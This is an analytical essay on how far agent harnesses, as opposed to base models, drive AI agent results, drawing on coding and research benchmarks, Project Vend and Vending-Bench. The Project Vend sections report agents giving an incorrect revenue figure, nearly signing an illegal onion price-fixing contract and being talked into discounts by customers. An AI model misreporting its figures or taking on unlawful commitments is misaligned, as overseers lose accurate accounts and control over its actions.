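Several groups have run the same models in more than one harness, and their headline results contradict each other. In a study of agents for scientific work, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained differences in success. In an experiment on programming tasks, scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. Most of the contradiction comes from which models, harnesses and tasks each group chose.

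### Studies in which the model dominates

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses across eight scientific domains, in more than 25,000 runs. One harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. The other let the model request tools in a structured format. Tasks ranged from setting up molecular simulations to working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

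To compare how much different factors contributed to agents' success, the researchers gave each model a set of test questions for each domain and estimated its knowledge and reasoning ability from its answers. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from these abilities, the task, the harness and how much detail the agent received. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

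The paper's summary slightly overstates the base model's share by giving it as 41.4%. The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model in each domain, so the figure also includes differences between domains for the same model. The direction of the result is still clear, because scores differed more between models than between harnesses in nearly all the environments.

The 1.5% is less informative than it looks about how much agents depend on what people built. Both harnesses were thin loops that gave the model access to the same tools, more than 90 in all, which the researchers had made for the environments. Nobody ran the agents without these tools, so the figure measures only the effect of choosing between two ways of calling them.

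The same study includes a much stronger intervention, in which the researchers copied part of an earlier run into the agent's context before it started. In domains with a well-defined procedure, such as predicting properties with machine learning, one or two successful steps were enough to beat the baseline. In domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, only a nearly complete successful run helped. So task-specific help can matter a lot on tasks where the choice between two general loops hardly matters.

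Exgentic, a benchmark from IBM, supports the same conclusion with more harnesses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes it as a comparison of five harnesses and five models on six benchmarks, with no harness customised to solve a particular benchmark. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of harness, although the harness still mattered for a given model.

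An anonymous blog post, *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), reports that the model explained 28.2% of the variance in Exgentic and the harness 0.6%. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the original. The blogger also says that the agents had no memory of earlier tasks. If so, Exgentic could not detect the benefits of a harness that stores experience. The blogger's own system did 12 points better when it retrieved good material from past work, but that is a correlation over ten tasks.

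### Studies in which the harness dominates

The ratio of 7.8 comes from Zhang and colleagues, the group that proposed the Harness Card. They ran each pairing of model and harness twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the average success rates were:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
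| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the context. The improved harness added retries and a way to shorten the context. The full harness also made the agent check itself at every step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5 points.

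The researchers picked these three models because they were close together on a public coding leaderboard. That fits their claim, which covers only models of comparable ability, but it also accounts for much of the 7.8 ratio. The 8.5 to 13 points are more useful than the ratio because they come close to a harness gap in the sense used here. But the full harness contains nothing specific to these tasks, so the points measure the value of a better general harness, not a tailored one.

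Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap ranks when the harness changes, and find six swaps in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. Their evidence that the harness affects performance is fairly solid, but their evidence that it changes how the models rank is much weaker.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment of their own but analyzed broader data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that typically runs a model on each benchmark in both a general harness and one made for that benchmark. For 18 models, they predicted the logit of each score from the benchmark and the price of the run. These two factors explained about half of the variation (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). Adding a term for each harness improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model.

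The method probably favours harnesses over models. Most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so the regression could fit each one's effect to that benchmark alone. It estimated a single effect for each model across all the benchmarks, even if the model was good at programming and bad at browsing the web. Better models also tend to cost more, so controlling for price removes part of their advantage.

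The harnesses also have few models in common. Hardy and colleagues analysed a later and larger set of runs from the same leaderboard. For a benchmark of programming-contest problems, they list 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 pairings, so just one model had run in both harnesses.

Gundlach and colleagues found that, in some cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a change of harness can lower the price as much as two years of progress. This is the strongest case, and it compares the cheapest results in each harness, which may come from different models. The specialised harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate on one set of scientific programming tasks, but on GAIA, a set of general research questions, it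 helped some models and harmed others.

Hardy and colleagues used these data to estimate how well a ranking would hold up with new tasks or a new harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete agents and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models inside them. A firm can therefore trust such a leaderboard to pick the better finished agent for similar tasks. The leaderboard is much weaker evidence that the winner contains the better model, particularly because each benchmark on it had only two or three harnesses.

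### Why the shares disagree

A variance share depends on what the experimenter puts side by side. With two models that differ by $M$ points, two harnesses that differ by $H$ points and no interaction, the harness accounts for

$$\frac{H^2}{H^2 + M^2}$$

of the variance among the four scores. The wholesaler's invented results show how easily this changes. Suppose that, besides its own tests, it tries a rival firm's tailored harness, and also a second new model that is almost as good as the first.

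| What the wholesaler compares | One model | Other model | Harness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new model, minimal and tailored harness | 20%, 50% | 45%, 70% | 60% |
| Old and new model, tailored harness and rival's harness | 50%, 54% | 70%, 74% | 4% |
| Two similar new models, minimal and tailored harness | 43%, 68% | 45%, 70% | 99% |

The new model books 70% of the invoices in the tailored harness in every row, and its harness gap is 25 points in both rows where it was measured. The model's need for tooling stays the same, but the harness share goes from 4% to 99%. The study of scientific agents resembles the second row because it compares models released a year apart in two similar loops. The experiment with the three coding models resembles the third row.

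The formula also exaggerates differences between effects because it squares them. A harness effect twice the size of the model effect accounts for 80% of the variance. The square root of the ratio of the shares gives the ratio of the effects' typical sizes. If the Exgentic figures are right, the model effect was about 7 times the harness effect, although its share of the variance was 47 times as large. For Ríos-García and colleagues, the model effect was about 5 times the harness effect. For the three coding models, the harness effect was 2.8 times the model effect.

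The percentages also refer to different totals. The 1.5% is a share of the variance that the statistical model explained, while Exgentic's two figures are shares of all the variance. Those two figures add up to less than 29%, so most of the variance must come from other sources, such as task difficulty and chance.

The tasks can reverse the result even if the models and harnesses stay the same. Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Fail*, combined four general harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) with up to four models on six benchmarks. With some extra systems for reference, this came to 52,168 runs. Four of the benchmarks have results for all 16 pairings, and splitting the variance of the published average scores gives these shares:

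| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (customer services) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 (repairing code) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The interaction column includes some chance variation, but how much harnesses appear to matter still depends heavily on the benchmark. They made almost no difference on VitaBench but mattered far more than models on LOCA-Bench, where Codex CLI averaged 57 points across the four models and the other harnesses averaged between 15 and 25.

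Tuning affects the shares too. *MASEval* (2026) compared three agent frameworks and found that the framework made about as much difference as the choice among models of similar capability. Part of this difference arose because the smolagents framework requires a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to ask the user for one clarification after another. Dropping that rule for GPT-5-mini would lower the harness share without any change to the models. A different spending limit can also change the shares.

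Forecasts of how agents will spread should therefore not use any of these percentages. A gap in points is less general, but other people can measure it again because it comes with a named model, two named harnesses and a set of tasks.

### Clean runs and changing rankings

Besides scores, *When Agents Fail* reports the *valid completion rate*, the share of runs that end normally with something to grade, right or wrong. This distinguishes agents that broke down from agents that finished the job badly. At the wholesaler, a run that books the wrong amount would still count as valid, but one that crashes before making an entry would not.

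A high rate is no guarantee of good work. On ClawMark, the office tasks on which Kimi did so poorly in Pi CLI, the model had these results in the other three harnesses:

- in Codex CLI, 100% valid completions and a score of 12 out of 100
- in OpenCode, 88% and a score of 70
- in DeepAgents, 53% and a score of 59

The harness with the highest rate of valid completions had the lowest score of the three. In DeepAgents, nearly a third of the score came from runs that did not end properly but had already done part of the work. The valid-completion rate is therefore more useful for diagnosing problems than for choosing a harness. If the rate is low, the likely problems are time limits, malformed requests and poor recovery from errors. If the rate is high but the score is low, this suggests checking the agent's planning, or whether the harness lacks support that the task needs.

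The share of runs a model finishes properly also doesn't measure its independence from the harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished 91% to 94% of its runs properly in each of four harnesses, averaged over four benchmarks, but its score on LOCA-Bench ranged from 21 to 51 depending on the harness.

The rankings in this study change too much to blame on chance alone. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek beat MiniMax by 36 to 31 in Codex CLI, but MiniMax won by 63 to 32 in OpenCode. MiniMax did better in Codex CLI on LOCA-Bench, where it scored 87, ahead of GPT-5.5 in the same harness with 76. On AgentSkillOS, where agents select prepared skills and hand over finished files, MiniMax scored 36 in Codex CLI and 93 in OpenCode. The advantage depends on the combination of model, harness and task, and can't be predicted from only two of them.

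Changing models can therefore turn a firm's good harness into a poor one, which adds to the upkeep. OpenCode was still a safe choice because it stayed first overall when the researchers left out any single model or benchmark, although the rankings below it changed.

All four harnesses are general products, not built for these benchmarks, yet MiniMax scored 13 on LOCA-Bench in one and 87 in another. A 74-point gap can therefore appear without any tailoring. A firm could close that gap by downloading a different harness, but if it had tested only the worse one, it might have hired programmers instead.

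### A preregistered test on GAIA

Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and planned analysis for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data. This limited the freedom to try many comparisons until one showed a large gap. The experiment tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from the two easier levels of the GAIA benchmark. Each model attempted each question three times in each harness, which made 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 were completed.

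The first harness was ReAct. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed progress. In the third, the model first wrote a plan without access to tools and then carried it out. The same model filled every role.

The largest difference was 28 points, on the Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% in the harness with the rater. These figures leave out the many runs that were lost to an error in the connection to Anthropic's service. Most of the lost runs were in the two planning harnesses, and they included nearly a fifth of the Opus runs in the one with the rater. Starace's primary analysis counts the lost runs as failures, which reduces the gap to 14 points. The higher figure is fairer if the lost runs would have gone like the others, but they may have been harder than average, because the error arose when agents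 fetched web pages.

It is also unclear which part of the harness produced the gain. The two planning harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser instead. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with that of the tools. Opus gained almost the same amount over ReAct in both planning harnesses, 1.20 and 1.29 on the logit scale, so a good part of the 28 points may come from the search tool. Agents in ReAct also averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, compared with 9 and 6 in the others, which would fit with their having to click through pages to find what a search returns at once.

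Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, contrary to the plan. This kept the comparison equal, but a harness with a separate planning step probably helps more when the model can't reason at length before it acts, so customers who leave reasoning on might see smaller gaps between harnesses.

The gaps differed a lot between models. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the five, varied by 23 on Level 1, largely because it got only 23% right with the harness that planned everything in advance. Structure that people add can therefore lower a weak model's score. Starace's measure, the best harness minus the worst, doesn't show this. It also can't be negative, so chance alone produces a small gap.

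Cost did not rise with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the plan-first harness had the highest score on Level 2 (86%) and the lowest cost ($0.23 per correct answer). The most expensive pairing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the harness with the rater, cost $1.20.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Without the lost runs, the gaps for the three Anthropic models were:

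| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Level 2 | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where the most capable model gained the most. One possible explanation is that Opus can answer most Level 1 questions in any harness, so it has little room to improve, while on Level 2 it still needs help and is capable enough to use it. If so, a later model might be able to answer most Level 2 questions in any harness too. However, the three models were on sale at the same time, so the table compares model sizes rather than successive generations.

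The survey by Guo and colleagues reports SWE-bench Verified scores for several generations of models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores range over 20 points, from 33.6% to 53.6%. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the open harnesses score within 4.4 points of each other. Most of the apparent narrowing as models improve depends on a single old result. The 33.6% entry is labeled June 2024, while the other entries use the October 2024 version of the model wherever they specify one. Without that entry, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores are within 4.6 points of each other. The newer group also combines two models whose scores differ by about 7 points in the same harness.

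A more useful comparison from the same survey sets mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, against the best score that anyone reported for each model:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% to 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 to 6.5 points |

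The range for Opus 4.5 reflects two reasoning settings. The gap shrinks with each model, which is decent evidence that a minimal harness is enough for a growing share of these tasks. Part of the decline occurs because scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ. In logits, the gaps are 0.45, 0.36 and between 0.25 and 0.38, so the gap may not have shrunk at the last step. The best scores all come from Anthropic's own set-ups, and Guo and colleagues warn that such results differ in more than the harness.

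Other benchmarks show no such decline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5's score varied by 15.7 points between harnesses, and the scores of three newer models varied by 13.7 (GPT-5.3-Codex), 18.4 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 20.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Gemini CLI, their makers' own products. Gundlach and colleagues speculated that Anthropic gains an advantage by developing Claude and Claude Code together. The Claude result counts against this, although Claude Code did very well on one benchmark in their data.

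The harness's effect on Claude Opus 4.5's score varies with the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test than SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to figures compiled by Morph, a vendor. That gap of 9.5 points is larger than any of the estimates for this model in the table above. In logits it is 0.38, which is no larger than the table's upper estimate. A similar advantage may produce a larger gap in points on a harder test. If so, it would make sense for the gap to close on any fixed set of tasks as models master it, and to reappear once firms give their agents harder work.

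The evaluation organisation METR compared its own general harnesses with the coding products. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant difference for either of the two models tested. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, METR's more elaborate harness, in 14.5%.

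The Opus result is more relevant to a minimal harness because Triframe has extra agents that give advice, propose actions and rate those actions. METR also checked whether a tight token budget had held Claude Code back, but raising the limit from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its estimate. The products may still have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in occasionally. For example, although there was no user, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its runs by offering to do more.

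The results suggest that a simple loop can match a polished general product on software tasks that agents do alone, though METR acknowledges that finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate one. The results aren't evidence of a trend, because METR had also seen no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025. Simple loops still require some labour. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original paper on time horizons, which is one of the few figures for hours in this literature.

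All of METR's harnesses were general, so its results can't show whether strong models still benefit from a harness made for a specific task. Rodionov tested this on ARC-AGI-3 by comparing a general agent built on Codex with a harness made for those games. The tailored harness still did better with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than any in the METR comparison. It contained no additional rules or solutions and mainly organised the agent's work by level and attempt and controlled when to restart a game.

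Rodionov then gave the general agent one piece of the tailored design, a script that restarts the game after a loss. The script closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, even though the agent already had instructions for restarting the game itself. Some of the remaining gap may come from extra computation, which the experiment did not hold equal. The agent's ARC-AGI-3 score also rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points when a single general sentence in the prompt encouraged it to stop and report difficulties and a script then told it to carry on, though it used more tokens.

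## Measuring the gap in a running business

The effect of tooling is harder to measure in a running business than in a coding benchmark, which can run the same task through two harnesses. By the time a shop installs new software, its customers, its stock and often the model running it have changed too. This happened in Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop during 2025. The shop lost money in the spring and made money in the autumn, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the software.

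### The first phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers roughly the shop's first month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided what to stock and what to charge, and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Its harness included web search, a tool for changing prices at the checkout, and a store of notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model's context. It also had an email tool that couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs staff answered as wholesalers, but the agent didn't know this.

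The agent found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful items, but it was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and its purchase of a large number of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

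Anthropic thought that many of these mistakes very likely happened because the agent needed more tooling, meaning more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. It expected better models to help as well. Tooling explains some of the mistakes better than others. An agent that can see what a cube cost is less likely to sell it at a loss. In the Irn-Bru case, however, the agent already had the offer and a search tool, so it's hard to say what software was missing.

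### The second phase

In December, Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) described these changes:

| Change | Effect that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, in place of Sonnet 3.7 | No separate figure |
| Customer records | No separate figure |
| Inventory list with purchase costs | No separate figure; the aim was fewer sales at a loss |
| Web browser for comparing prices and delivery times | Helped a lot, together with the procedure below |
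| Required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Higher prices, longer waits; among the most effective changes |
| "CEO" agent that sets targets and approves exceptions | About 80% fewer discounts, half as many giveaways, three times the refunds, twice the store credit |
| Separate agent for custom merchandise | Decent profits on many products |
| Laser etching machine, bought by Andon Labs | Made it much easier to profit from some tungsten cubes |
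| Stronger prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Second machine in San Francisco, new ones in New York and London | No separate figure |

The CEO agent, called Seymour Cash, turned down over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the CEO agent, and notes that it shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. On some nights the CEO and the shopkeeper talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". The merchandise agent did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

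Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly profit with sharp losses in April and May and steady gains from October. The agents still needed a lot of live human help. People stocked the shelves, had to be consulted on purchases because the agent had no access to a payment interface, and intervened when the agents ran into trouble. In one case, the two agents were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids it.

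### Why before and after isn't enough

Set out as a crossed design, the project has results for only two of the four cells:

| | First-phase harness | Second-phase harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | No result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No result | Mostly profitable weeks |

The difference between the two known cells is the model effect in the old harness plus the harness gap of the new model, or $M_0 + G_1$ in the notation used for the wholesaler, and the two cells alone don't show how much comes from each. Suppose the shop went from losing $100 a week to earning $150. The new tools were worth $200 a week if Sonnet 4.5 would have lost $50 a week with the old ones, but only $30 if it would have earned $120.

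The Decoder nevertheless concludes that structure drove profitability more than raw intelligence. Anthropic's own report ranks the procedures and tools above the CEO agent but never compares them with the change of model. The dates don't help much to separate the two, because the steady profits began at about the time the shop could have switched to Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29, 2025. At the end of August, Andon Labs had reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, although one deployment already had a CEO agent over two others. In the same report, a Sonnet 4 agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Something that changed after August seems to have mattered, but it could have been the new model, the procedures, or both.

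The customers could also explain the difference between the phases, because Anthropic admits that its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. The phases also can't be treated as two separate periods, since Anthropic says that there was no sharp boundary between them and that it kept changing the design throughout.

The profit chart also combines all the locations, which makes losing weeks rarer even if none of them improves. Suppose each machine earns $50 in an average week, with a standard deviation of $200. One machine then loses money in about 40% of weeks. Four such machines together lose money in only about 31% of weeks, if their results are independent.

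The evidence for the procedures is what Anthropic's staff saw the agent do. Before the change, it quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery time without checking either. Afterwards it looked both up, and its quotes became higher and more realistic. This is decent evidence that the procedure changed the quotes, because the effect followed directly from the instruction. It's weaker evidence about profit, since higher prices and longer waits also lose orders, and it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have checked without being told.

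Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the set-ups from both phases, but doesn't report how either one did. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, a version with a CEO agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to break it, so this isn't a fair test of the harness. But a similar design made money in one office and lost it in another, so a gap measured with one group of customers may not hold for another group.

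### Three designs that could separate them

The experiment could compare the harnesses from the two phases while keeping the model, starting money, payment rights and restocking fees the same in every shop. The staff need a written rule for when to step in, for example only to stop something illegal. Otherwise they will probably help the struggling agents more, which will make the gap look smaller than it is.

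An experimenter could run *parallel shops* by pairing offices of similar size and tossing a coin in each pair to decide which office gets the second-phase harness. Holidays, supplier price rises and fading novelty would then affect both conditions. The shops should be in different buildings so that they don't compete for customers. Otherwise, if one agent offers discounts, people will buy there, and the other shop's sales will fall for reasons unrelated to its own tools.

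In an *alternating* design, one shop switches between the harnesses, in an order drawn at random for each week or block of weeks. Each shop is compared with itself, so it doesn't matter if employees are hungrier at one office than at another. The order is random because a fixed schedule might coincide with paydays or the weekly team lunch.

The third design introduces the *tools in random order*. Every shop starts with the first-phase harness and receives the customer records, the cost list and the required price check one at a time, a few weeks apart. Three tools can arrive in six orders, so six shops can cover them all. In most weeks some shops have a given tool and others don't, which separates the tool's effect from that of the season. This suits a company that wants to keep every improvement. However, a tool's effect may depend on which tools came before it. The cost list might do little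 until the price check makes the agent look at it, and six shops are too few to establish that.

These designs measure the model effect only if some shops also run the old model. Project Vend's two empty cells could still be filled this way, as long as Sonnet 3.7 remains available.

### What one week leaves for the next

Switching back and forth between harnesses works only if the effects of one end when the other takes over. In a shop they don't, because stock, memory and reputation all carry over.

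Stock left over when the harness changes is mostly an accounting problem. Suppose the agent spends $300 on drinks in its last week with the new harness and sells them for $450 in its first week with the old one. By cash flow, the new harness lost $300 and the old one made $450. Charging the cost when the drinks are sold gives the old harness a profit of $150, which is better but still credits it for drinks the agent chose while using the new one. The experimenter can tag each item with the harness in use when it was ordered and report the leftovers separately.

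Memory is harder to control for. If the agent finds a cheap supplier while using the browser and writes the address in its notes, it will keep buying from that supplier after the browser is removed. Keeping separate notes for each harness prevents this. Wiping the notes at every switch would too, but would understate the value of customer records, which builds up over months.

Switching harnesses doesn't reset a shop's reputation, so customers who got a free tungsten cube last week will ask for another this week, whichever harness is running. The usual remedy is to switch every few weeks and discard the first week of data after each switch. If profits are still drifting in the third week of a block, discarding one week was not enough. Carry-over usually makes the two harnesses look more alike than they are. Running separate shops in parallel largely avoids it, but each shop needs to begin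 with fresh stock, fresh notes and customers who haven't met the agent before.

Customers also know that they are part of an experiment. At every one of its deployments, Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day to fool the agents or make them misbehave. It welcomed these as free safety testing and accepted that they might make the deployments less realistic. When measuring a harness gap, the attempts will make protections against manipulation look more valuable than they would be in a normal shop, and better stock planning look less valuable. Customers will notice that an AI runs the shop, but they don't need to know which harness it is using that week. It would also help to count the attempts under each condition, because a condition that happens to attract more of them is a harder test.

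Profit figures should come from till and bank records, not from the agents. In one message, the agent Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 still to go. The correct figure is $12,350.80.

### How many shop-weeks

Suppose that weekly profit varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $200, and that the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ of $100 a week between two harnesses. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each condition needs

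$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \cdot 7.85 \cdot 200^2}{100^2} \approx 63 \text{ shop-weeks.}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With one shop in each condition, the test would take over a year. If the true difference is $50, the number rises to about 250 shop-weeks, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. Even a $100 difference may be too large to expect, since Andon Labs' seven machines had sold just over $14,000 in total by August 2025, or about $2,000 each. Andon Market's five months provide about 22 shop-weeks, all from one shop and without a comparison.

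More shops shorten the experiment, but by less than the formula suggests, because weeks in the same shop resemble each other. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between shops, and $m$ the number of weeks that each shop runs. The number of shops needed in each condition is then

$$k = \frac{63\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}{m}.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, an experiment with five shops per condition needs to run for 13 weeks. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a 13-week experiment needs 17 shops per condition. Running it for a year lowers this only to 14. However long it ran, it would need at least 13 shops per condition, so five would never be enough.

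This is the best argument for alternating, which cancels the lasting differences. With the same $\rho$ of 0.2, an alternating design needs about 51 usable weeks per harness, which takes two years in a single shop. Ten shops that switch every four weeks and discard the first week after each switch can collect enough in 16 weeks. The calculation assumes that the harness is worth about the same in every shop.

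Adding the old model in a crossed design, with 32 shop-weeks in each of four cells, takes hardly more shop-weeks than the simple comparison and estimates both the average harness gap and the average model effect. But testing whether the harness gap is $100 a week smaller for the new model than for the old one would take about 126 shop-weeks per cell, which across all four cells is nearly ten years of a single shop.

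These figures assume that profits vary in an ordinary way, but agents sometimes fail spectacularly. Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, ran several models in a simulated vending business and found that every model had runs that derailed, for example because the agent forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule, and most of those runs never recovered. If one week in fifty brings an extra loss of $2,000, the standard deviation rises from $200 to about $344, and the number of shop-weeks needed rises from 63 to 186. A spending limit reduces the problem, as long as it's the same in both conditions. The report should give the number of disasters separately, because a firm may care more about those than about the average week.

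### Counting pricing errors

A shop has one profit figure a week but may give dozens of quotes, so an effect can be detected much sooner from errors in the quotes. Suppose 15% of quotes are below cost with the old harness and 5% with the new one. Detecting this difference takes about 140 quotes per condition, compared with 63 weeks of profit figures. With one shop in each condition giving 40 quotes a week, collecting the quotes takes under a month.

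A shop can also randomise individual quotes. Every request that comes in over Slack goes to the same agent, but for a random subset, the harness makes the agent check the price before quoting. One shop would then finish the experiment in about seven weeks. This works for procedures and tools that act on a single request, but not for customer records or a CEO. Customers also talk to each other, so someone who gets a cautious quote may send a colleague to ask again.

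The danger is that errors fall and profits don't rise. An agent that turns down every special order makes no pricing errors and earns nothing on special orders. The CEO agent is a real example, because its success at cutting discounts and giveaways says little without the refunds and store credit. Anthropic gives only relative changes, so suppose the weekly amounts were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
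| Discounts | $100 | $20 |
| Giveaways | $40 | $20 |
| Refunds | $30 | $90 |
| Store credit | $20 | $40 |
| Total | $190 | $170 |

Discounts fall by $80, but the shop saves only $20. If refunds had started at $50 instead of $30, the total would have risen from $210 to $230, and the CEO would have cost the shop money while meeting its most visible goal. So an experimenter should choose the intermediate outcomes in advance, include those where a loss could reappear, and convert them all into dollars. Orders that customers abandoned after a quote are also worth counting. Profit remains the main outcome even if the experiment is too small to measure it precisely. In that case, the experimenter should report fewer pricing errors and an unknown effect on profit.

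### A year in simulation

A simulation avoids most of these difficulties because it can rerun the same year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. Its score is its bank balance after one year. Sales depend on factors including price, weekday, season and weather. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

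Every model gets the same prompt and tools, and its score is an average over several runs. The results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November. The other results come from Andon Labs' September 2026 pages. The fees come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Model fees per run |
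|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

With only five or six runs per model, a lead of a few hundred dollars means nothing, and even Gemini's $969 lead over Astra could be chance, but the larger differences are clear. By September, the record had been rising by about $822 a month while the tools stayed the same. This is good evidence that a better model can earn much more with tooling people have already built. A newer model isn't always better, though, since Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.

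The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard can't show how much the models depend on that tooling. It covers dozens of models, but their harness includes notes, reminders and commands made for running a vending machine, and nobody has published scores without these aids. The benchmark therefore fills only one column of the crossed design.

Filling the other column would cost much less than 63 shop-weeks, but how much depends on what Andon Labs's ± figures mean, which it doesn't explain. If they are standard deviations between runs, a typical value might be $1,500, and nine runs per harness would usually detect a difference of $2,000. With GPT-6 Sol, those 18 runs would cost under $1,900. If the figures are standard errors, the runs vary more than twice as much, and the test would need about 45 runs per harness and cost about $9,400.

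But the result would apply only to simulated customers. They respond to the price and sometimes want refunds, whereas Anthropic's employees invented voting results, asked for gold bars below market value and talked the agent into discounts. A tool that helps an agent refuse such requests would look useless in the simulation. People also do none of the work there (delivered goods enter the storage inventory automatically), so the experiment can't measure how much live human help a harness saves.

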